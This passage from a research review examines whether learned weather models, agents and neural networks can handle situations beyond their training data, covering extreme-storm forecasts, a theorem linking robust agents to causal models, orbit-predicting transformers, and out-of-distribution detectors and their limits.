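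The fully trained networks therefore predicted the strength of Category 5 storms fairly well without reproducing one of the main physical laws that govern them. Good forecasts of familiar storms are poor evidence that a network has learned the underlying physics. The result also casts doubt on the popular remedy of penalising a network in training for breaking physical laws. The fully trained networks succeeded without the balance, so its absence was probably not why the others did worse, and enforcing it might not enable them to extrapolate.

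### Twice the rain Dubai had ever had

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, killing five people and causing insured losses of about $3 billion. In the ERA5 dataset, rainfall averaged over a square 100 km wide around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest figure between 1979 and 2020 was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues estimate that rain this heavy falls there about once in 150 years, although with so few data the plausible range starts at 38 years and has practically no upper limit.

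They examined forecasts from three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, AIFS from ECMWF, and FuXi from Fudan University.

| | Peak rain in 12 hours around Dubai |
|---|---|
| Highest value in the training data | 33 mm |
| April 2024 storm | 60 mm |
| GraphCast and AIFS, five days ahead | over 50 mm |
| GraphCast, eight days ahead | over 40 mm |
| FuXi, five days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, one day ahead | 44 mm |

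GraphCast and AIFS might have learned about such heavy rain from storms in other places. The storm's rainfall was far beyond anything in the local record, but when the team searched the rest of the Northern Hemisphere between 20 and 50 degrees north, they found many winter storms of the same type in the training data with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The storm was therefore a regional gray swan.

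To test this, the team trained GraphCast further on altered data for 2008–2017. They capped 12-hour rainfall at 30 mm in storms of this type outside Dubai and left Dubai's records unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for April 2024 then dropped to slightly above 30 mm. If it had been extrapolating from Dubai's own weaker storms, the change should have made no difference. GraphCast still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its accuracy on 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

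This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence of what it would have predicted if those storms had never occurred. The altered data falsely paired the winds and humidity of severe storms with only 30 mm of rain. GraphCast may have learned that such storms never bring more than that, rather than merely lacking examples of heavier rain. Removing the storms and training the model from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would settle the question, but the team considered this too expensive.

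They also looked for signs of extrapolation and found none. The five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023 each brought roughly 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts predicted only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included wetter storms. A model that underestimates rain within the range of its data seems unlikely to predict rainfall totals beyond it.

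Blurring could also explain these low forecasts. Learned models tend to blur small features, partly because of how their developers score them in training. If a model predicts a small patch of heavy rain 50 km from where it falls, the score penalises it twice, once for rain in the wrong place and once for the rain it missed. Predicting moderate rain over a wide area is safer. Blurring gets worse the further ahead a model forecasts, which would explain why FuXi predicted 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead. Sun and colleagues therefore accept that blurring may have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

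The wind and humidity around Dubai were also less unusual than the rain, because each was high but within the range of local records. The combination of strong southerly wind and very moist air was new there, and it carried an unprecedented amount of water north. An analyst who checked each input separately would have found nothing outside the training range, although the output was nearly double the local maximum.

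### Record heat, cold and wind

Two experiments on storms cannot show how learned models handle extremes in general. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested learned models more broadly in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month at every land location outside Antarctica. They then collected every case in 2018 or 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm.

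Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, FuXi and another learned model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The learned models were mostly more accurate over 2020 as a whole, but HRES was better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length, with the largest gap in short forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The team concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if there were a soft cap on their forecasts near the local record.

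This conclusion has met strong objections, mainly because these learned models produce a single forecast that estimates the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given all available information, tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The best forecast of the average is 38°C. On such days that end up above 40°C, the temperature averages about 41.1°C, so the forecast is on average 3.1 degrees too low. On those that end up above 42°C, it is on average 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin above the record, even though no better forecast of the average exists.

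Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Beyond the record*. They also point out that the original comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis, a different estimate of the same weather. In their tests of two-day forecasts in 2020, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when both were scored against ERA5, but larger errors when both were scored against the operational analysis. On wind records that had occurred, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the case for a weakness in the learned models is strongest for wind.

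A fairer test would measure the probability a model gives to a new record. In the example, a good forecaster should give a 16% chance of passing 40°C and a 2% chance of passing 42°C. Newer learned models can give such probabilities because they produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same period. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the learned models' errors were 18–34% lower for record heat and 34–41% lower for record cold. For record wind, three of the models were 16–19% better and the fourth was 29% worse. All four learned models' advantages on temperature records shrank in longer forecasts.

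The learned models' lead on heat grew to 55–62% for temperatures at least two local standard deviations above the record. But only 28 cases in the data were that hot, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the learned models gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, three of the four learned models did worse than the ensemble. For equally extreme cold, all four did better than the ensemble on the cases that occurred.

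Three other studies also weaken the claim of a structural problem. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that learned ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble on record heat in every region and at every forecast length they considered, and that weather station measurements confirm this. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores single forecasts by how much information they contain about extremes, and finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that all the models it compares contain similar information. HRES predicts records much more often, so it scores better when only the extremes that happened are counted and worse when false alarms are penalised heavily.

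These studies are good evidence that learned models can forecast records, but they provide little evidence about the kind of extrapolation tested in the cyclone experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else. A day of 41°C may be unprecedented in one town and routine in another with similar summers. Most of the records could therefore be regional gray swans, which a model can predict by translocation.

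### Better tracks and stronger winds

Newer models also forecast tropical cyclones better than FourCastNet could. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They could compare predicted positions for 41 hurricane-strength storms from 2025. In about 90% of them, the best learned model, Google DeepMind's FGN, gave more probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the places where the storm went.

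FGN and an older DeepMind model, GenCast, still made the peak winds too weak in short and medium-range forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. But in the two learned models' forecasts, the rank correlation between a storm's peak wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 and −0.84, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. This is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, because a model can pass it by giving stronger winds to storms with lower pressure, even if every wind is too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the result does not show the models have learned a physical mechanism.

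Part of the weakness comes from the training data. ERA5's grid points are about 28 km apart, too far apart to capture the narrow ring of strongest wind around a hurricane's centre, so even a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a database of expert records as well as global weather analyses. The database contains the position, wind speed and size of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. At each step, the model predicts both the global weather and these properties of any cyclones.

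For storms in 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones' average error in a storm's predicted position five days ahead was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Three days ahead, its wind speed forecasts were on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a high-resolution American model built for hurricanes. Alet and colleagues equate that gain with a decade of progress in physics-based models. WeatherNext Cyclones was also better at predicting which storms would strengthen abruptly, as Hurricane Lee did. On a measure that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, it scored about 0.5, and the leading operational models scored just under 0.3. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using its predictions during the 2025 season.

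### Why recent storms are a weak test

Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. That is a fair claim about extremes in general. But before testing the model on each year, they retrained it on all data through the end of the previous year. When it forecast the hurricanes of 2024, its training data included decades of Category 5 storms from around the world, through 2023. The newer models in the cyclone benchmark also had many strong storms in their training data.

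The cyclone experiment shows why success under these conditions proves little about unprecedented storms. When FourCastNet was trained on all the data, it also forecast the Category 5 storms of 2018–2023 fairly well. The same network, trained without strong storms, predicted that a growing hurricane was about to weaken. Anyone who had tested only the first version would have had no reason to suspect this failure. The test storms came after the training data in both cases, but only the first version had trained on storms of that strength.

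The success of WeatherNext Cyclones is what we would expect if learned models need examples. It predicts intensity better because its developers gave it better records of intense storms, and there are no such records for a storm stronger than any observed. The model might still extrapolate, since its ensembles can have up to 1,000 members and some of them might contain a storm beyond the historical range. To find out, its developers would have to withhold the strongest storms and train it again. That would take a lot of computation, since training 25 versions of FourCastNet, which needs much less computation to train, took about 700 processor-days.

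The gap also matters for climate research. Learned models can run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones, so climate scientists hope to use them to simulate thousands of years of weather and count how often the worst storms occur. If a model cannot produce storms stronger than those in its training data, those storms will be missing from the counts however long the simulation runs, and they will look impossible.

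Reweighting the training data cannot add storms that the data lack. Sun and colleagues think it more promising to generate these storms with a physics-based model, using methods that steer simulations towards rare events, and add them to the training data. The network would then learn about unseen storms from equations that apply to them, although any errors in the simulations would carry over to its forecasts. The team also suggests looking for early signs that a forecast is failing, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have little to detect early on if a storm starts weak and becomes unprecedented only later.

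For now, Zhang and colleagues recommend running both types of model side by side. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai rain quite accurately, so a forecaster with both would have had two warnings. If a learned model predicts a moderate hurricane and a physics-based model predicts one stronger than any on record, the learned model's better average score is not a good reason to trust its forecast.

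## Whether adapting to change requires a causal model

In the cyclone experiment, networks forecast strong storms in an ocean where their training data had none, although the forecasts violated one of the main physical laws governing such storms. A network may be able to adapt to one kind of change this way, but a system that adapted to enough different changes would seem to need a model of what causes what, even if nobody had built causal reasoning into it. Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a version of this claim in 2024. Their result applies only to systems that already adapt, so it does not show that a given system will adapt to new threats.

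### What Richens and Everitt proved

The theorem is about an agent, meaning any system that makes decisions, that faces a single choice. Its environment consists of a set of variables, a causal diagram of them, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some or none of the variables before it chooses, and its payoff depends on its choice and on some of the variables. A doctor who sorts patients by risk is an agent in this sense.

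Someone then changes the environment through local interventions. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, for example by fixing it at one value, adding a constant to it or swapping yes and no. The change can also be a mixture, such as a 30% chance of one intervention and a 70% chance of another. The agent receives a description of the change but cannot practise under the new conditions, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. Regret measures how far the agent falls short:

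regret = best possible average payoff − the agent's average payoff

If the regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, directly or through other variables. If the regret is small, the choices give an approximate model, which may lack some weak arrows and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to calculate good choices under all these changes.

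The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's choice does not alter the variables that determine its payoff. Guessing whether it will rain qualifies, but seeding the clouds does not.
- No single choice is best in every environment. If carrying an umbrella were always best, an agent could cope with any weather without knowing anything about rain.
- The variables have a limited number of values and include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
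- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the list of variables and how the payoff depends on them.

As with the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions take up zero volume among the possible environments. For example, one variable might affect how widely another varies but not its average. If only the average matters for the payoff, the agent can ignore the first variable and still choose perfectly.

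### Reading probabilities from bets

The proof resembles finding out someone's probabilities by offering them bets. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a water tank stays dry, and a seller raises the price a penny at a time. An agent that maximises its average winnings buys as long as the price is below its probability that the tank stays dry, so if it stops at 70p, it is acting on a probability of 70%. If the true probability is 70% and the agent keeps buying up to 75p, it loses up to 5p per ticket on average. An agent whose regret never exceeds 1p at any price must therefore stop within 1p of the true probability.

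Bets on an undisturbed tank reveal only an ordinary probability. To get causal information, the seller has to repeat the bets under interventions. Suppose the agent stops buying at 70p if the seller says she will close a valve, and at 10p if she says she will open it. If the agent's regret is zero, those are the true probabilities, and the valve affects the tank. If she said instead that she would move the needle on the tank's water gauge, the price would stay the same.

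The payoffs in the theorem are fixed, so there is no price to raise. An experimenter varies a mixture of interventions instead. Suppose the agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether the tank stays dry. With probability q the experimenter closes the valve, and otherwise she floods the tank by hand. The probabilities here come from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025):

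- The guess "dry" is correct with probability 0.7q.
- The guess "flooded" is correct with probability 1 − 0.7q.

The two are equal when q is 5/7, or about 71%. An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 can raise q until the agent switches from "flooded" to "dry" at 5/7, then calculate 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7.

The observer can then work back through the diagram. Suppose the agent's guesses imply that the tank stays dry 40% of the time when nobody touches the valve. The valve must be closed half the time, because 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. The observer has learned how often the valve is closed from an agent that made guesses only about the tank. The observer can use the same method to find what causes the valve to open, and what causes that. Richens and Everitt tested this method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how errors in the reconstructed models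 depend on the agent's regret.

### Agents that pursue goals of several steps

An agent may also have to cope with new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider environments with a limited number of states, all of them visible to the agent, where each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence. It achieves every goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability of success, so δ is a failure rate relative to a perfect agent. An observer can then work out the probability p of any outcome of any action from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

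√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method again depends on finding where the agent switches. For example, suppose a robot must press a button 50 times and must choose at the start between two goals, getting a light to come on at most k times or getting it to come on more than k times. If its choice switches when k reaches about 35, the light must come on about 70% of the time. Longer sequences give finer estimates, which is why n is in the denominator.

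This requirement does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. An agent that wants the light on now only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. It would press the same button whether the chances were 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices do not narrow the possible range of any of the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. The 2024 theorem covers single choices because the experimenter can vary the mixture of interventions. In an unchanging environment, only goals with several steps force the agent to weigh one probability against another.

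The bound is weak for rare dangers. If an agent handles goals of 50 steps with a failure rate of 10%, the error for an outcome with a probability of 1% can be up to 2.1 percentage points, so the agent's success is compatible with a model in which that outcome never happens. Ruling out such a model with the formula requires an agent that can handle goals of about 220 steps, or about 22,000 steps for an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000. An agent may know more about rare outcomes than this, but we could not infer that from its success on shorter goals.

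Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the reconstructed probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. These probabilities describe what each action does, but they generally don't show which of two variables in the same state causes the other. Adapting to a changed environment can depend on knowing this, so it requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

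Two later results relax other assumptions. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves tools and transforms products. The version in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* covers only perfect agents and does not recover the probabilities of variables that the agent's decision affects directly. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) finds that a capable agent that can see only part of its environment needs a memory that works like a running estimate of what it cannot see.

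### Why this does not guarantee that a system will cope with a new threat

According to Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that does well under every permitted change has a causal model. To apply the theorem to an unprecedented threat, we would already have to know that the agent does well when the threat arrives, which is what we wanted to find out. An agent that has done well under 50 changes has probably learned something about causes, and Richens and Everitt expect that one could reconstruct a less complete model from it. But if a water tank has a crack that opens only at a level nobody has tried, an agent can get every bet about the tank's valves right without knowing about the crack.

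The theorem is more useful in reverse. If nothing in an agent's training determines what a change would do, the agent cannot be sure of coping with that change. In the invented asthma hospital, for example, the records left open whether 25% or 5% of asthma patients would die on an ordinary ward. A ticket that pays £1 if such a patient dies on the ward is worth 25p in the first case and 5p in the second. An agent trained only on the records must set the same maximum price in both cases. Its best choice is 15p, which risks a regret of 10p either way.

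Richens and Everitt draw a similar conclusion about transfer learning, in which developers train a model in some settings and use it in another. They say it contains a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data and built-in assumptions don't determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no algorithm can guarantee low regret after an intervention on either variable.

A threat may also involve something that is not on the list of variables. Richens and Everitt note that adding a variable to the environment is not naturally an intervention on the existing ones. The theorem does not cover a bacterium new to a ward's ventilation unless someone included it beforehand as a variable whose usual value is "absent".

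*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a detailed commentary on the AI safety research website *Alignment Forum*, makes two further objections. One is that the agent learns about each change from a description that comes from outside the environment, whereas a real agent has to notice changes with its own sensors. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection, arguing that coping with an unannounced change is harder and so requires at least the same knowledge as coping with an announced one. This defends the theorem, but it also means that a system could pass every test with announced changes and still fail to notice a real one.

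*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) deals with unannounced changes by giving the agent a causal model from the start. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of a current state and a possible change, and updates these probabilities after every observation. It cannot tell some changes apart. For example, if a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning every tail into heads and half the heads into tails. The agent can consider only changes to variables already in its model.

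The commentary's other objection is that the reconstructed model describes how the agent behaves, which does not show that the agent contains such a model as a separate part or consults it. That seems right. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the agent will choose well, but it matters to anyone who hopes to read a network's causal beliefs from its internals.

### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

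Some researchers have looked for such models directly, and planetary motion makes a good test because the right answer is known. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law can also be used to predict what would happen in situations nobody has seen. For example, if the sun suddenly lost more than half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape into space. A forecaster who only continued the ellipse would wrongly predict that the planet would stay in its orbit.

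Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It then predicted positions in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

To find out whether the network had learned more than the shapes of orbits, the team gave it a little extra training on a new task and examined how it generalised. A network that represents orbits by masses, distances and velocities should quickly learn to calculate forces, because force is a simple function of these quantities. The team supplied 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, the team used software that searches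 for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, all of them wrong. One was

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not even include distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

This does not conflict with the theorem of Richens and Everitt, because the network only had to continue orbits under unchanging physics. As with the hurricane forecasts, accurate predictions were poor evidence that the network had learned the physics. But the test shows only that the network did not apply Newtonian forces to a new task. Forces may still play a part in its orbit predictions, since the extra training may have failed to draw on information the network had. Researchers can also test only for theories they already have in mind.

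Vafa and colleagues trained such networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. When a reconstructed board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as their original task required. Nothing would lead a system that learns this way to represent a danger that never affected its training task.

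### How a shorter memory produced forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that a transformer can learn forces if its designers make three changes. First, they entered each coordinate as an ordinary number. The original network received each one as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together, and did so only roughly. Second, they added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors. Third, they limited how many past positions it could use. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time steps are short, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

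The team then tested whether a simple weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could reproduce the force or the shape of the ellipse. This method is called linear probing. The R² values depended on how far back the network could look:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same type of network learned a model like Newton's or like Kepler's, depending on the length of its memory. The Kepler-like version, which had the longer memory, predicted orbits better because a long record averages out noise. A developer who chose the more accurate version would therefore have chosen the one that represented forces less well.

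A high R² in such a test shows that the information is present in the network in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. Better evidence would come from changing the internal numbers and checking whether the predictions change to match. Richens and Everitt mention an earlier Othello study that did this with a network's internal representation of the board, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear probing also requires researchers to know what they are looking for.

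Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the underlying mechanism can predict situations strictly outside its training data. Their own network, whose memory was limited to two positions, would probably fail if the sun lost half its mass. Every simulated sun had the same mass, and two positions are not enough to reveal a change, so the network would keep predicting the usual pull. The team chose the two-position limit because they knew the form of Newton's laws. For a threat that works by an unknown mechanism, nobody could say in advance which restriction would help.

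### Learning how to experiment from other people's records

A system that lacks the right causal model might still be able to find it by experiment. Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a system can learn from records alone how to experiment. They trained agents to imitate an expert who first experiments to find which variables affect a goal and then uses the results to pursue it. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. They could also experiment on new sets of variables.

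This is compatible with the limits on learning causes from observations. The records did not contain the new causal links, but they showed how to find such links by changing one variable at a time, seeing whether the outcome changed, and then using whatever worked. In a more complex environment, the agents needed explanations in ordinary language to learn this strategy. Language models could also learn it from a few worked examples with explanations and reasoning.

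The agents had to be able to intervene after training, which is impossible with a hurricane and could kill patients in the asthma hospital. An agent that had learned only to try each option and compare the results would have no reason to avoid moving asthma patients to the ward unless it already had other evidence that the ward was dangerous.

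## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A system that cannot predict what will happen in a new situation may still recognise that the situation is new and leave the decision to someone else. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The detector needs no examples of the threat because it learns only what normal inputs look like. Most detectors give each input a single score and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold, so they differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

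### Confidence, distance and likelihood

Many detectors reuse an ordinary classifier, such as a network that sorts photos into ten classes. For an input x, the network outputs one number per class, f₁ to f₁₀, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers to probabilities:

p(class y | x) = e^(f_y) / Σᵢ e^(fᵢ)

The simplest detector takes the highest probability as the network's confidence and raises an alarm if it is low. But softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. With three classes, a photo with outputs of 10, 2 and 1 and another with outputs of 5, −3 and −4 both get a confidence of 99.95%, although the second produced much weaker outputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep this information by calculating an energy instead:

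E(x) = −log Σᵢ e^(fᵢ)

The two photos have energies of about −10 and −5, and the one with the higher energy counts as less familiar. In a real example, a network trained on photos of animals and vehicles had a confidence of 1.0 for a familiar photo and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. Their energies were further apart than their confidences, at −11.19 and −7.11.

Another type of detector uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the class outputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a common version, which works roughly as follows:

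1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the average features μ_c of each class c, and a table Σ of how much the features vary around these averages, separately and together.
3. For a new input with features z, calculate the squared distance to the nearest class: min_c (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ.

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against the normal spread. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25.

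A likelihood detector needs no classes. Its developers train a generative model, which assigns a density p(x) to every possible input, to maximize the sum of log p(x) over the normal examples. The detector then raises an alarm for any input with a low p(x).

### Setting the alarm threshold

Developers can set the threshold for any unfamiliarity score using only normal data. They score a batch of normal inputs that the detector did not train on and put the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of unfamiliarity. About 1% of normal inputs will then raise a false alarm.

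Image researchers usually accept a 5% false alarm rate and report the miss rate, the share of foreign images that raise no alarm. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, Liu and colleagues reduced the average miss rate over six sets of foreign images from 51% to 33% by using energy instead of softmax confidence. These figures depend on which foreign images the researchers collected, so the miss rate for a threat that nobody has seen is unknown.

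The false alarm rate can also drift, because normal inputs change. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate on recorded network traffic. On later traffic from the same recordings, the rate was between 1.4% and 1.6%.

### Foreign images that score as more normal

A likelihood detector can fail completely, even though it seems the most principled of these methods because it directly models what is normal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained a generative model on the same photos of animals and vehicles, then measured how many bits it needed per colour value in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. It needed 3.46 bits for new photos of animals and vehicles and only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers. An image has 3,072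 colour values, so the model gave the typical house number picture a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than the typical photo. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the inputs with the highest density may be unlike anything the model normally produces. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every real sequence has around 60 heads, and 100 heads would strongly suggest a different coin. The team therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical, not just high enough. This worked in several of the difficult cases. Li and colleagues object that "typical" has several definitions, which can give very different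 results, and that the choice between them may be arbitrary.

They also show that a better model of normal data can make a worse detector. Suppose normal readings vary around 0 and foreign readings around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the normal readings rates −2 as suspicious as 2, although foreign readings are almost never as low as −2. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, would rate readings as more suspicious the higher they are, and so separate the two groups better. But nobody could choose that model without knowing that foreign readings tend to be high.

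### Why no detector works for everything

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm can learn from normal data alone to detect foreign data. By their definition, an algorithm succeeds if, as the training data grow, its average error approaches the lowest error its type of model can achieve. It must do this for every combination of normal and foreign data that the problem allows. They proved that if the problem allows every combination, no algorithm succeeds, apart from trivial cases.

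Detection is difficult when an input could be either normal or foreign. A login from abroad may come from an employee on holiday or from a thief with the employee's password. Whether to raise an alarm depends partly on how common thieves are, and training data without thieves cannot show that.

Learning can fail even if normal and foreign inputs never overlap. Roughly speaking, some normal inputs are too rare to appear in a given training set, so a detector may not be able to tell them from foreign ones. For standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that without overlap the task is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible small colour photos has about 7,400 digits, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

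More restricted problems are easier. For instance, the theory supports detection of images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. In a later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits for detectors judged by AUC and again advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that a weaker definition of learning makes several, but not all, of the impossible cases possible.

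Experiments also suggest that different anomalies need different detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect. One detector worked best for a stuck control, and another worked best for changes in how the lander responded, though it detected them only after a delay.

### Detectors that answer a different question

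Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers have a more basic fault, which is that their scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. A confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which of its labels to use, and a distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has the features that separate the two animals.

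Their experiments show both kinds of error. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could distinguish dogs from the familiar images. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, confidence-type scores had an average miss rate of over 60%. The networks also often had low confidence on familiar photos that showed several objects.

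One remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on foreign examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of foreign images improved detection on most tests, but made the network over 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar images.

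A detector that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it usually gives the right result, as such detectors tend to for inputs very different from the training data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for OpenMax, an older method, on the photos of animals and vehicles. OpenMax missed 23% of handwritten digits but 48% of photos from a similar collection with other classes. The paper's own method is competitive on average, though not the best on every set of images. Larger networks trained on more varied data do better, but Li and colleagues found that even the largest network they tested lacked some of the features needed to separate similar images.

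### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar input would sometimes be wrong about threats, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. When a company installs new software, for example, its network carries new kinds of traffic, all of which may be harmless. Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, note that the pandemic disrupted many companies' detectors when millions of employees suddenly began working from home.

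The opposite error is worse, because a threat made of familiar parts raises no alarm. A thief with a stolen password may log in at a normal hour and open the same files as the employee. In the pneumonia project, the records included many patients with asthma, so another one would have looked normal. The plan to treat such patients at home was new, but a detector that checked only patient data would have had no information about it. The weather model that failed without warning also started from storms of ordinary strength.

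Familiar programs can behave in unusual ways. *GRASP* (2026) describes a detector that looks for programs departing from their usual behaviour. In one test, it raised alarms about 37 of 388,181 running processes, and only two of the 37 came from programs absent from the training data. An attacker had misused the web browser Firefox, so a search for unknown programs would probably have missed the attack. The main evaluation had counted this attack as missed, but clear signs of it appeared among the alarms after the team retrained the detector with finer time steps.

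### Nine real alarms in 100,000

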